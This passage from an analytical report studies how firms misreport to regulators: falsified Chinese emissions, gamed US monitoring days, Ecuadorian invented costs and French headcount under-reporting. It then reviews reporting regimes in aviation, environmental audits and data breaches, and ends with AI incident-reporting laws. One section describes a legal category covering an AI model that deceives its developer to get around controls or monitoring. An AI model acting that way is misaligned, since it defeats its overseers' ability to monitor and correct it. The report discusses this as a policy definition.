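(The paper states the changes in log points, so that the 40 per cent appears there as 51. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

The stricter limit evidently worked in the less polluted regions. Plants there reported lower emissions, and satellite data showed most of the same fall. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70 per cent of the local capacity, reported emissions and satellite readings in these regions fell by almost the same amount. In the key regions, plants reported an even larger fall, but the satellite detected none.

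Other polluters could explain the discrepancy if their emissions rose just as the power plants' fell. Karplus and colleagues checked instrument readings from nearby factories outside the power industry and found no significant change. The discrepancy also remained when they excluded the winter months, when heating boilers run. The data can't rule out that some plants shifted production to dirtier units that had no instruments, which would have misled the authority without any false readings.

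One piece of evidence points more towards tampering. Plants sometimes stopped sending data for a few weeks and reported that their pollution controls weren't working properly. In the key regions after the deadline, their readings were much cleaner when the data resumed, whereas in the less polluted regions readings changed little after such gaps. Real repairs would also have made the readings cleaner, but then the satellite should have detected some improvement.

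The main weakness is the small number of plants. The key-region estimates use 190 monthly observations, equivalent to about six plants observed for the whole period. By the usual statistical standard, the satellite data are compatible with a real fall of up to about 17 per cent. They would have shown a fall of about 28 per cent if they had tracked the reported fall as closely as they did elsewhere. The estimate of the reported fall is also imprecise, so the size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

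Many plants also reported their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100 per cent to around half when the stricter limit took effect, and nearly half of the plants still hadn't complied two years later. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal. Smaller plants with older boilers, for which meeting the new limit would have been expensive, were the least likely to comply.

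China had historically punished falsifying data less severely than breaching an emissions limit. In the basic reporting model, if the penalty for falsifying is only half the cost of an honest reading, a firm tells the truth only when the probability of detection is at least two-thirds. The stricter limit raised the cost of honest readings for plants that couldn't meet it, without a stronger deterrent against lying to offset the increase. Karplus and colleagues recommend heavier penalties for false data, instruments on every boiler, and more time for plants to meet tough limits.

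### Clean air one day in six

American counties must keep fine particles in their air below a national limit. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits and more inspections, and the county can lose federal money for highways. The authorities measure the particles by drawing air through filters, which a laboratory then analyses. In the early 1990s, running a site cost roughly $41,000 a year if it measured daily and $21,000 if it measured every sixth day. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore lets many sites measure every sixth day, and it publishes the dates before the year begins.

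Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle levels were 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The causal claim is unusually strong, because hardly anything else that affects air pollution follows a six-day cycle. Zou also found no gap where polluters had no reason to time their emissions around the schedule, either because the sites measured every day or because they tracked other hazardous pollutants, on the same six-day schedule, with no legal limit to enforce. When the authorities closed 490 of the six-day sites, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and the gap disappeared.

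A gap of 1.6 per cent is small. Because one day in six is measured correctly, the official average understates the true one by about 1.3 per cent. But the gap was over 7 per cent when the county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If the gap stayed at 7 per cent all year and a county's monitors recorded an average of 14.5, its true average would be about 15.3, assuming particles at ground level moved in proportion to the satellite readings. The county would pass despite exceeding the limit.

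It is less clear who was responsible. Factories don't usually see last month's readings from the local monitors, but county and state officials do. Zou looked at the warnings that local governments issue on days of bad air, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Officials were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The difference amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings alone can't explain the gap. Counties with large gaps tended to have many makers of wood products, whose plants run at roughly 60 per cent of capacity and can easily postpone a day's work. This correlation across counties doesn't show that officials asked any plant to do so.

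This wasn't false reporting, because the air really was cleaner when the filters were running. Zou found little sign that polluters compensated by emitting more on other days, so people near the monitors breathed slightly cleaner air than they would have without them. The harm was that the EPA decided which counties needed stricter rules by averaging accurate readings from an unrepresentative sample of days.

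More frequent measurement seems to help. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou mentions a significant response at those far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to game, but the filter method takes so much preparation that local staff would have to know the dates in advance and might pass them on.

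Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. If an authority treats missing readings as harmless, the local officials who run the monitors can easily avoid recording a bad week by switching them off.

### Ecuadorian firms and their invented costs

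Tax authorities have tried to get around such problems through *third-party reporting*, in which someone other than the taxpayer tells the authority about the taxpayer's income. For example, an employer reports its workers' salaries, and a company reports what it bought from each supplier. The authority can then easily detect an understatement by comparing the taxpayer's figure with the third party's.

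Ecuador started doing this on a large scale in 2011. Firms there already had to list their purchases by supplier to deduct them from their value-added tax. The tax authority could add up what a firm's customers had listed, along with export and credit-card records, to work out a minimum for the firm's sales. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that firms reported revenue below that minimum on 24 per cent of their tax returns.

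In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms with discrepancies and asked them to amend their returns. In the notices about 2008, it told firms only that their declared revenue was too low. In those about 2009 and 2010, it included the figure it had calculated. All the notices concerned past years, so firms could change only their reports of what they had done. Firms that received no notice almost never amended an old return, so it is reasonable to attribute the amendments to the notices.

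Only 11 to 19 per cent of the notified firms filed an amended return, depending on the year. The authority had sent the notices by email to save money, and some went to dead addresses. But many firms probably ignored the notice because it posed little threat. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand.

When the notice gave the authority's figure, firms that raised their declared revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy, and more than a third of amending firms matched the figure exactly. When the notice gave no figure, the average was 36 cents. These firms apparently underestimated what the authority knew and admitted roughly what they thought it knew.

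Ecuador taxes profit, and for every extra dollar of revenue, firms also declared 96 cents more in costs. On these averages, a firm whose customers' records revealed $100,000 of missing sales would add about $93,000 to its revenue and $89,000 to its costs, leaving a little under $4,000 of extra profit. Firms had to give 15 per cent of profits to employees and pay a quarter of the rest in tax, so the state would collect about $800, compared with nearly $20,000 if the firm had not declared the extra costs.

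Carrillo and colleagues doubt that busy accountants had merely overlooked some transactions and, prompted by the notices, went back to enter both the sales and the expenses. Of the firms notified, 28 per cent had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. The profit rate on the added business was unrelated to the rate the firm had originally declared, whereas the two should have been related if the missing transactions were a forgotten share of the same trade. Firms also tended to put the new costs in categories that were hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

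Even so, some of the added costs may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues point out that the authority chose firms to audit partly by how low their profits were relative to their revenue. A firm that wanted to avoid attention therefore had reason to hide both sales and expenses, so that it looked like a small business with a normal profit margin. There is some support for this in the records, where 26 per cent of returns also declared lower costs than the firm's suppliers had reported. To the extent that firms were restoring real expenses, their amended returns were more truthful than the tiny gain in tax suggests. The authority couldn't tell which costs were real without an audit, which third-party reporting was supposed to make unnecessary.

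Stronger monitoring of one line of the return thus shifted misreporting to another, as Holmström and Milgrom's account of work with several tasks would predict. Carrillo and colleagues cite a similar case in the Philippines, where importers responded to a crackdown on one way of avoiding customs duty by switching to another. Third-party reporting should work better for employees whose only income is from one employer, because they have little else on the return to adjust, whereas businesses nearly always have some costs that nobody else reports.

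### French firms with 49 employees

Until recent reforms, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with its own budget, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers, and send the labour ministry detailed monthly information about its employment contracts. In the tax data, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used this peak to estimate how much the duties cost. In most economies the number of firms declines smoothly with size, following a power law. Garicano and colleagues fitted such a curve to French manufacturing firms. They found more firms than it predicted just below 50 employees, fewer from 50 to the high fifties, and a lasting shortage of larger ones. Firms with 49 employees were also more productive than the general trend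 would suggest, as one would expect if some of them could have grown but chose not to. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had 49 again the next year, while only 4 per cent of those with 47 stayed at 47.

They concluded that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly a firm becomes harder to manage as it grows, and other assumptions gave estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent. In the model, the economy loses 3.4 per cent of national income if French wages can't easily fall, and 1.3 per cent if wages are fully flexible.

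On this reading, the peak is a clear case of avoidance. The study can't show how much of the effect comes from the reporting duty, because all the obligations began at the same firm size. One of the other obligations, setting up a works council, probably costs firms more than filing a monthly form.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, give a very different explanation. The size in the tax data is whatever the employer writes on the form. Employers also have to declare each worker to the social security system, which uses the information to calculate pensions and other benefits, so leaving someone out is much harder. When Askenazy and colleagues counted the workers in those records, the peak at 49 disappeared, because many of the firms that reported 49 employees on the tax form had 50 or more.

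Employers often get their headcount slightly wrong, and about half of those well below the threshold declared fewer workers than the social security records showed. The share rose to about 70 per cent among firms with a true size of around 50. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which brought the declared headcount down to 49. This pattern is still visible among firms that would have had to leave out more than 20 workers to reach that number.

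If errors in the social security data had blurred a genuine peak, one would expect a symmetrical pattern, with an unusual number of firms with 48 recorded workers declaring one too many. Askenazy and colleagues found no such pattern.

Under-reporting seems to have helped firms avoid the works-council duty. The law based that duty on a measure of full-time workers over several months, not on the headcount in the tax return. Yet the share of firms that had a works council, or had at least held an election for one, jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reached 50, but not when the full-time measure reached 50. Among firms with a true size of around 70, more than half had filed no report of a works-council election. The official count was complicated, and the employees and unions who might have demanded a council lacked the information to calculate it. Labour inspectors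 had access to workers' records but used them mainly to look for people whom employers hadn't declared at all.

Garicano and colleagues tested their results on the social security data and found a smaller jump at 50. Their estimate of the cost was similar, because it depends mostly on the shortage of firms at all larger sizes, not on the peak. Askenazy and colleagues, who reconstructed the counts worker by worker to match the legal definitions, saw no break in the data. The evidence from Askenazy and colleagues on the peak is more convincing, since it explains why the two sources disagree. It doesn't show that the duties cost firms little, because firms wouldn't have bothered to understate their size if the duties had cost nothing. But it does suggest that many firms evaded the duties by lying about their size while they kept growing. In that case, the economic loss would be smaller than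 3.4 per cent of national income, but there would be more damage to the authority's information.

A legal threshold is therefore only as reliable as the measurements used to apply it. If a firm does the measuring and nobody checks its figures against another record, researchers may mistake false reports for firms lawfully staying below the threshold, as economists studying France did for years.

### Information that firms do not control

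Firms mostly reported truthfully where the authority had its own measurement of the same thing and might use it. When Ecuadorian firms learned what their customers had reported, they changed their reported revenue to match it to the dollar, then offset the change by claiming more costs, which nobody else had reported. American counties had no gap around sites that measured every day. French employers were fairly accurate in the records that determined their workers' pensions and much less accurate on a form that nobody checked.

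Independent information didn't help when the authority left it unused. The French state had both headcounts throughout the period. Ecuador's tax office detected the missing revenue and notified the firms, but more than four in five of them took no action. In the basic model, discovery leads automatically to punishment, but in these cases firms were likely to be discovered and unlikely to face any consequence, and they responded to the low chance of a consequence.

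Automatic monitoring reduces the opportunities for fraud, but it still matters who looks after the instruments. Karplus and colleagues note that hand-collected pollution data are especially open to manipulation, citing an experiment by Duflo and co-authors (2013) with outside auditors in India. China has replaced much of its own manual measurement with automatic systems. *E vs G*, a study of Chinese polluters' financial accounts, cites *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* by Greenstone and co-authors as evidence that the automatic system improved the data and benefited the environment. The instruments in the power-plant chimneys were also automatic and published their readings every hour, but they were inside the plants, where managers who needed low readings could get at them.

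One remedy is to give the instruments to an outsider whom the polluter doesn't choose. China has done this by contracting private companies to run its air-monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that the assignment of companies to cities was unrelated to the cities' economies or earlier pollution, and that no company ran stations in a city where it was registered. The assignment was about as independent as it could be, but cities then began awarding other contracts to the company that monitored them, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time they signed. The contracts came from officials who were still eligible for promotion, while those aged 58 and over showed no such response.

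As the study's title suggests, cities may have been buying their monitors' goodwill. But a city might also have cleaned up its air when it placed the order. A drop in pollution alone doesn't show which happened, though a satellite comparison like the one for the power plants could. Either way, assigning auditors independently protects their independence only at the start if the audited party can hire them for other work the following year.

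A firm that can't manipulate one kind of information may manipulate another, as in Ecuador. *E vs G* proposes that Chinese polluters under closer environmental scrutiny have a motive to manipulate their reported earnings. If that is right, an environmental agency could judge its monitoring a success while investors received less accurate accounts, which the agency would have no reason to check because earnings aren't its responsibility.

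### What the studies varied

None of the four main studies compares a small penalty for false reporting with a large one. The stricter Chinese limit made an honest reading more damaging for plants that couldn't meet it. Under the American calendar, measurement took place on some days and not others, while the consequences of failing the national limit stayed the same. In Ecuador, the authority notified firms that it had found a discrepancy but didn't increase the fine for one. French firms took on more duties at 50 employees but didn't face harsher punishment for neglecting them.

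These results therefore support the less surprising of the two claims, that people disclose less when honesty exposes them to a harsher penalty. The larger gaps in American counties close to the limit are also consistent with this claim, because the sanction was the same for every county but mattered only to officials who had a real prospect of incurring it. The studies offer no evidence that a heavier penalty for lying makes firms lie more.

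If anything, the penalties for lying were too low. The headcount on the French tax form generally had no effect on a firm's tax bill, so understating it carried no fine. From 2010 a new local tax did depend on headcount for firms with premises in more than one municipality, and these firms risked a fine of €200 for each missing worker. The peak at 49 workers was still there in 2015, but this isn't a proper test of the fine, since many firms near the threshold had only one site and the new tax counted workers differently. Even a firm certain to be caught would have saved money by lying. Leaving out five workers would have risked a fine of €1,000, while Askenazy and colleagues put the direct cost of the duties at tens of thousands of euros for a typical firm.

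## Accident, pollution and data-breach reporting: does limiting punishment bring more reports?

In most of the field studies, firms stood to lose more by being honest than by staying quiet, and they avoided honesty. Since the 1970s, aviation authorities have been trying to make honesty less damaging by promising not to punish people for many of the mistakes they report.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

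In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into high ground, killing 92 people. The crash led to the first American system for reporting flight-safety problems, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, an account by an official of the Danish aviation authority. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started the programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to the space agency NASA, which can do neither, because it expected people to tell an outsider more. The FAA's guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) deals with a report:

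1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the FAA and to prosecutors or accident investigators, with the names left in.
3. With all other reports, they stamp the strip with the date and return it to the reporter as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy.
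4. They delete everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else in the report. If the hazard is urgent, they then alert the FAA.
5. NASA analyses the anonymous reports and publishes its findings.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports, and its rules forbid it to use them against anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of the mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she can show that she reported to NASA within ten days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

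For the pilot, the receipt works like free insurance. Suppose she strays into closed airspace, the FAA has a one-in-twenty chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost her $10,000 in lost pay. Reporting doesn't raise the chance of discovery, and it saves her 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 on average. If the suspension cost her $20,000, reporting would save her $1,000. A harsher penalty for the underlying mistake therefore gives her more reason to report. In the basic reporting decision, it gives her less reason to report, because the authority that receives the report also punishes the reporter. The insurance is worth nothing to a pilot who is sure nobody will find out, so this part of the incentive depends on the FAA's power to detect and punish.

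It is hard to say how much safer the system has made flying. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes congressional auditors who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating it. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of safety, because a rise may only mean that people have become more willing to report.

### Denmark's reports before and after 2001

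In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal what was in its incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Christensen states that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level.

Denmark's parliament changed the law unanimously, and the new system began in August 2001. It made failing to report illegal but barred prosecutions based on what people reported. The duty covers faults and irregularities that might have affected safety but didn't cause an accident or a serious incident. Officials may not disclose the reports, and doing so is a punishable offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

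Two years later the authority told an international conference that reports about flight operations had increased by more than 75 per cent. Its paper, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), gives a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24 per cent of them, or some 870, concerned air traffic control, and many of these were of a type that nobody had reported before.

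The 75 per cent rise may only be a recovery from the earlier collapse. Neither Danish account gives the starting year, but if the rise began from the low level of 1998, it brought reports back to only about seven-eighths of the 1996 figure (0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875), or slightly more. The new air traffic reports are better evidence that the authority was learning things it hadn't known. But the duty to report, the secrecy and the immunity all began together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them mattered. The earlier collapse is more informative on this point, because the change Christensen describes was a loss of secrecy, not a heavier punishment.

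More reports also don't necessarily mean more safety. After a campaign in autumn 2002 against *runway incursions*, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, Danish private pilots' recorded incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003. They then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006, which the authority saw as gradual improvement. The jump in 2003 probably reflects better reporting, since a safety campaign is unlikely to have doubled the number of mistakes. The later fall could mean that pilots were reporting less, but total reports averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, slightly above the 2002 figure. A general decline in reporting is therefore unlikely, though private pilots may still have reported less.

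### Prosecutions and the European regulation

Even an official process that ends without punishment can discourage reports. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but imposed no penalty. According to Moxon, an aviation journalist, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the case for a 50 per cent drop in reports. Eurocontrol was campaigning against such prosecutions at the time, so it had an interest in making this claim. But Dekker and Laursen also describe a wider pattern in which reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential, and fall sharply or stop when contributors risk exposure in court.

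If so, an authority that lowers its fines may get few extra reports as long as prosecutors and courts can still act on them. The controllers received about the lightest sentence possible, so the harm to them came from the trial itself.

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, combines penalties for not reporting with protections for people who report. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. Member states must set penalties for breaking the regulation. National databases must not record the names of people who report, and employers must not retaliate. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only through a report.

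The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or an obvious and serious disregard of risk. This exception follows the idea of a "just culture". Eurocontrol's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting & Assessment* (2006) bases that idea on the claim that very few unsafe acts are deliberate, and that those few deserve punishment. The exception is sensible, but reporters still face a risk because someone else will decide afterwards whether it applies to them. The regulation also leaves national criminal law in place, so it doesn't fully prevent another case like the Dutch one.

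There is little good evidence on what the regulation has achieved. For a 2025 student thesis, Bjørn and Grønlykke interviewed 13 European airline captains, who liked the idea of a just culture. They conclude that just culture's potential for reporting has yet to be realised. The sample is too small to show how often pilots report, but the finding is a reminder that people may not know about or trust a legal protection.

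An earlier European audit also raises doubts about how much reports matter. After two fatal accidents in 2001 and 2002, Eurocontrol announced that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on a lack of legal protection. Safety can evidently improve without better reporting. However, the audit relied at least partly on how well countries complied with safety rules, and an authority can learn little about unreported hazards from compliance with known rules.

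### Polluters that report themselves

Aviation reporting systems mostly protect individuals, but a company can be harmed by its own report in more ways. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors audited its emissions in Colorado, told the state that they were higher than anyone had thought, and was fined. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, use the case to explain why firms fear auditing themselves. An audit may also make it easier for the regulator to learn of a problem, for example from a disgruntled employee who found out about it through the audit.

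The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reduce that fear with its 1995 Audit Policy. To qualify, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, usually correct it within 60, take steps to stop it recurring, and cooperate. The EPA then waives the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, or cuts that part by 75 per cent if the firm met every condition except finding the problem through systematic auditing. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of firms that meet the relevant conditions. It may still collect any money the firm saved by breaking the law.

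Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and, if caught, would have to pay that amount plus $400,000 for the seriousness of the violation. Ignoring lawsuits and the cost of the filter itself, confessing without the policy costs $600,000, the same as getting caught, so silence is cheaper on average unless discovery is certain. With the full waiver, confessing costs $200,000, which is cheaper on average than silence if the chance of discovery is above one in three. With the 75 per cent reduction, confessing costs $300,000 and the chance has to be above one in two. If the EPA doubled the $400,000 portion to $800,000, those thresholds would drop to one in five and two in five. Heavier fines therefore strengthen the incentive to confess under the policy, because a firm that confesses escapes most or all of the increase.

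The policy excludes repeated violations, those that caused serious harm or might have presented an imminent danger, and anything the firm discovered through monitoring that the law already required. The last exclusion stops a firm from claiming a reward for doing its duty, but it also means that disclosing a violation found through required monitoring doesn't reduce the penalty. For example, a power plant whose compulsory instrument shows excess sulphur can't get the waiver by reporting the reading.

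### Which polluters came forward

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, and if they were immune from prosecution for what they disclosed. This evidence suggests that leniency and enforcement together encourage disclosure.

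*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased the use of the policy. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used it but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law.

The choice of comparison group may explain much of the disagreement. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the second group had probably faced more inspections than an ordinary company. If inspections prompt disclosure, comparing against such a group would tend to hide the effect. The study by Short and Toffel could instead overstate it, because inspectors visit troublesome facilities more often and those facilities have more to disclose. On balance, the evidence favours a role for enforcement but doesn't show how large it is.

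The violations that companies disclosed were often minor. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that companies used the policy mostly to disclose reporting violations, such as missing paperwork, and less often to disclose illegal emissions or permit breaches. Large companies used it more than small ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico likewise conclude that the typical violation disclosed under the policy was small compared with those inspectors found. Firms may have found few serious violations, or they may have found them and not disclosed them. The policy's limits would encourage silence, because firms get no relief for the violations that did the most harm.

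### What they did afterwards

A waiver for minor faults could still be worthwhile if disclosure leads firms to run their plants better. Toffel and Short tested this by comparing facilities that disclosed with others in the same industry with the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Of the 19,986 facilities in their matched sample, 688 had disclosed. They looked at abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, which regular auditing might prevent.

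| Change after disclosure, relative to similar facilities that did not disclose | Abnormal toxic releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All disclosing facilities | −20% | −17% |
| Those with a clean recent record | −23% | −23% |
| Those with recent violations or enforcement | no clear change | no clear change |

The first figure amounts to 0.35 fewer abnormal releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Regulators inspected the clean facilities less often afterwards and kept monitoring the others much as before. They seem to have trusted the facilities that deserved it, which gives little support to the fear that bad firms can escape scrutiny by reporting their own violations.

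Facilities chose whether to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A new manager who cared about the environment might have both disclosed old violations and fixed the tanks, and matching facilities on past inspections can't rule this out. Facilities also reported their own releases, but one that had just promised to audit itself would presumably count them more carefully, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The difference in releases between facilities with clean and poor records was only borderline statistically significant. In the version published in 2011, Toffel and Short report that disclosing firms also complied better with regulations.

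Fewer inspections after a disclosure are an incentive to disclose only if firms expect them. One former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat a disclosure as a warning sign. One inspector told them she would be less suspicious of a firm that reported its own violation, but another said he would be more suspicious. A firm deciding whether to report therefore can't know how its inspector will react.

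### Uber's concealed breach

Companies must usually notify the people whose data is stolen in a breach, which tempts companies to keep breaches secret. In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had copied data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driving-licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, had testified in a Federal Trade Commission investigation of a previous breach at the company.

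Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive revealed the breach a year later. Uber paid $148 million in a settlement with American states, and in October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

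American states already required notice of such breaches, so Uber's silence wasn't due to the lack of a duty or penalty. Reporting would have been unusually damaging because the commission was examining the company's security at the time. Discovery must also have looked unlikely once the hackers had a reason to keep quiet. The $100,000 payment is a real example of the spending on concealment in the formal models.

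The conviction made hiding a breach riskier for the person who arranges it, which a fine on the company can't do directly. A security chief who fears prison may insist on telling the authorities, or may leave the decision to lawyers and put less in writing. One case can't show which response is more common.

Companies that want credit for disclosing their own crimes must also decide quickly. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced a more uniform policy on such disclosures. Epstein Becker Green's *What General Counsel and Business Leaders Need to Know* warns that many organisations aren't prepared to decide in time to benefit. The law firm has an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible for any company where several managers must approve a report.

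### Forensic reports and the fear of lawsuits

After a breach, a company usually hires specialists to work out how the hackers got in. The company needs their written report to repair its defences, but a customer's lawyer can also use it to show that those defences were poor. Under American law, a company can sometimes withhold documents from the other side if a lawyer commissioned them to prepare for a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report by the security firm Mandiant. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work, and the court thought it would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

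Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often direct breach investigations with a future lawsuit in mind. Some tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, restrict who may read the findings, or ask for no written report. The company may then repair its systems with less guidance, and regulators and insurers have less information to learn from.

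Companies produce less information here because disclosing it could hurt them. A company can report the breach on time, obey the law in full, and still have little to say about the cause. A larger fine for late reporting wouldn't change that. It might help to bar courts from admitting the forensic report as evidence, much as the FAA is barred from using NASA's reports, but customers who lost data would then find it harder to prove that the company was careless. Aviation partly avoids this conflict because most protected reports describe events in which nobody got hurt.

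### A duty with protection for those who comply

The evidence favours a duty to report, a penalty for deliberate silence, and limits on using a prompt and honest report against the person who made it. Voluntary reporting alone is not enough. In healthcare, it missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). The authority also needs its own sources of information, such as inspectors or whistleblowers, because a firm that expects never to be caught has little reason to seek leniency. The cartel experiments also support combining a penalty for silence with leniency for those who report, since leniency raised reporting without any change in the fine for silent members.

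Nobody has tested the parts of this arrangement separately in a real industry. The best evidence that exposure to punishment discourages reporting comes from pilots and controllers, who can benefit greatly when an authority promises not to punish them. But a company may fear its customers and their lawyers more than the authority. ASRS and the Audit Policy also do not protect reports of the most serious events, which companies and individuals are most tempted to hide because disclosure would hurt them most. A legislature could extend protection to these events, but it would then have to explain to the victims why the company had escaped punishment.

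Recent proposals for AI borrow from several of these designs. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want NIST, the US standards agency, to run a voluntary, anonymous incident database modelled on ASRS. For severe incidents, they propose mandatory disclosure modelled on the securities regulator's rules on cyberattacks. Aviation draws a similar line between near misses and accidents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose safe harbours for good-faith safety research and audits, on condition that auditors follow established best practice. Protection under the Audit Policy also depends on good conduct, but by the company reporting its own violations rather than by an auditor.

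## Incident-reporting duties on AI developers and the first year under them

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US state law to require frontier developers to report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315. In the European Union, the AI Act has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that the Act does not specify.

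| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the incident | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

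SB 53 gives all frontier developers the same duty to report incidents, but it lets California fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An event must fall into one of four categories, three of which require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The report has to contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

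California's developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, which makes disclosure less risky for developers by keeping the reports from journalists and competitors. The law also excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 does not bar the Attorney General from using one in a lawsuit over the incident, so developers have much weaker protection than pilots who report to NASA.

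### What a $1 million fine can achieve

In the basic reporting model, a developer reports if R ≤ Np/(1 − p), where R is the cost of disclosure, N the penalty for silence and p the detection probability. Solving for p gives

p ≥ R/(R + N).

Under SB 53, N is at most $1m. The table compares this with the European maximum for a hypothetical developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, which is 3 per cent of that revenue, or $600m.

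| Cost of disclosure, R | Detection probability needed under SB 53 | Detection probability needed under the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | 50% | 0.2% |
| $5m | 83% | 0.8% |
| $20m | 95% | 3% |
| $100m | 99% | 14% |

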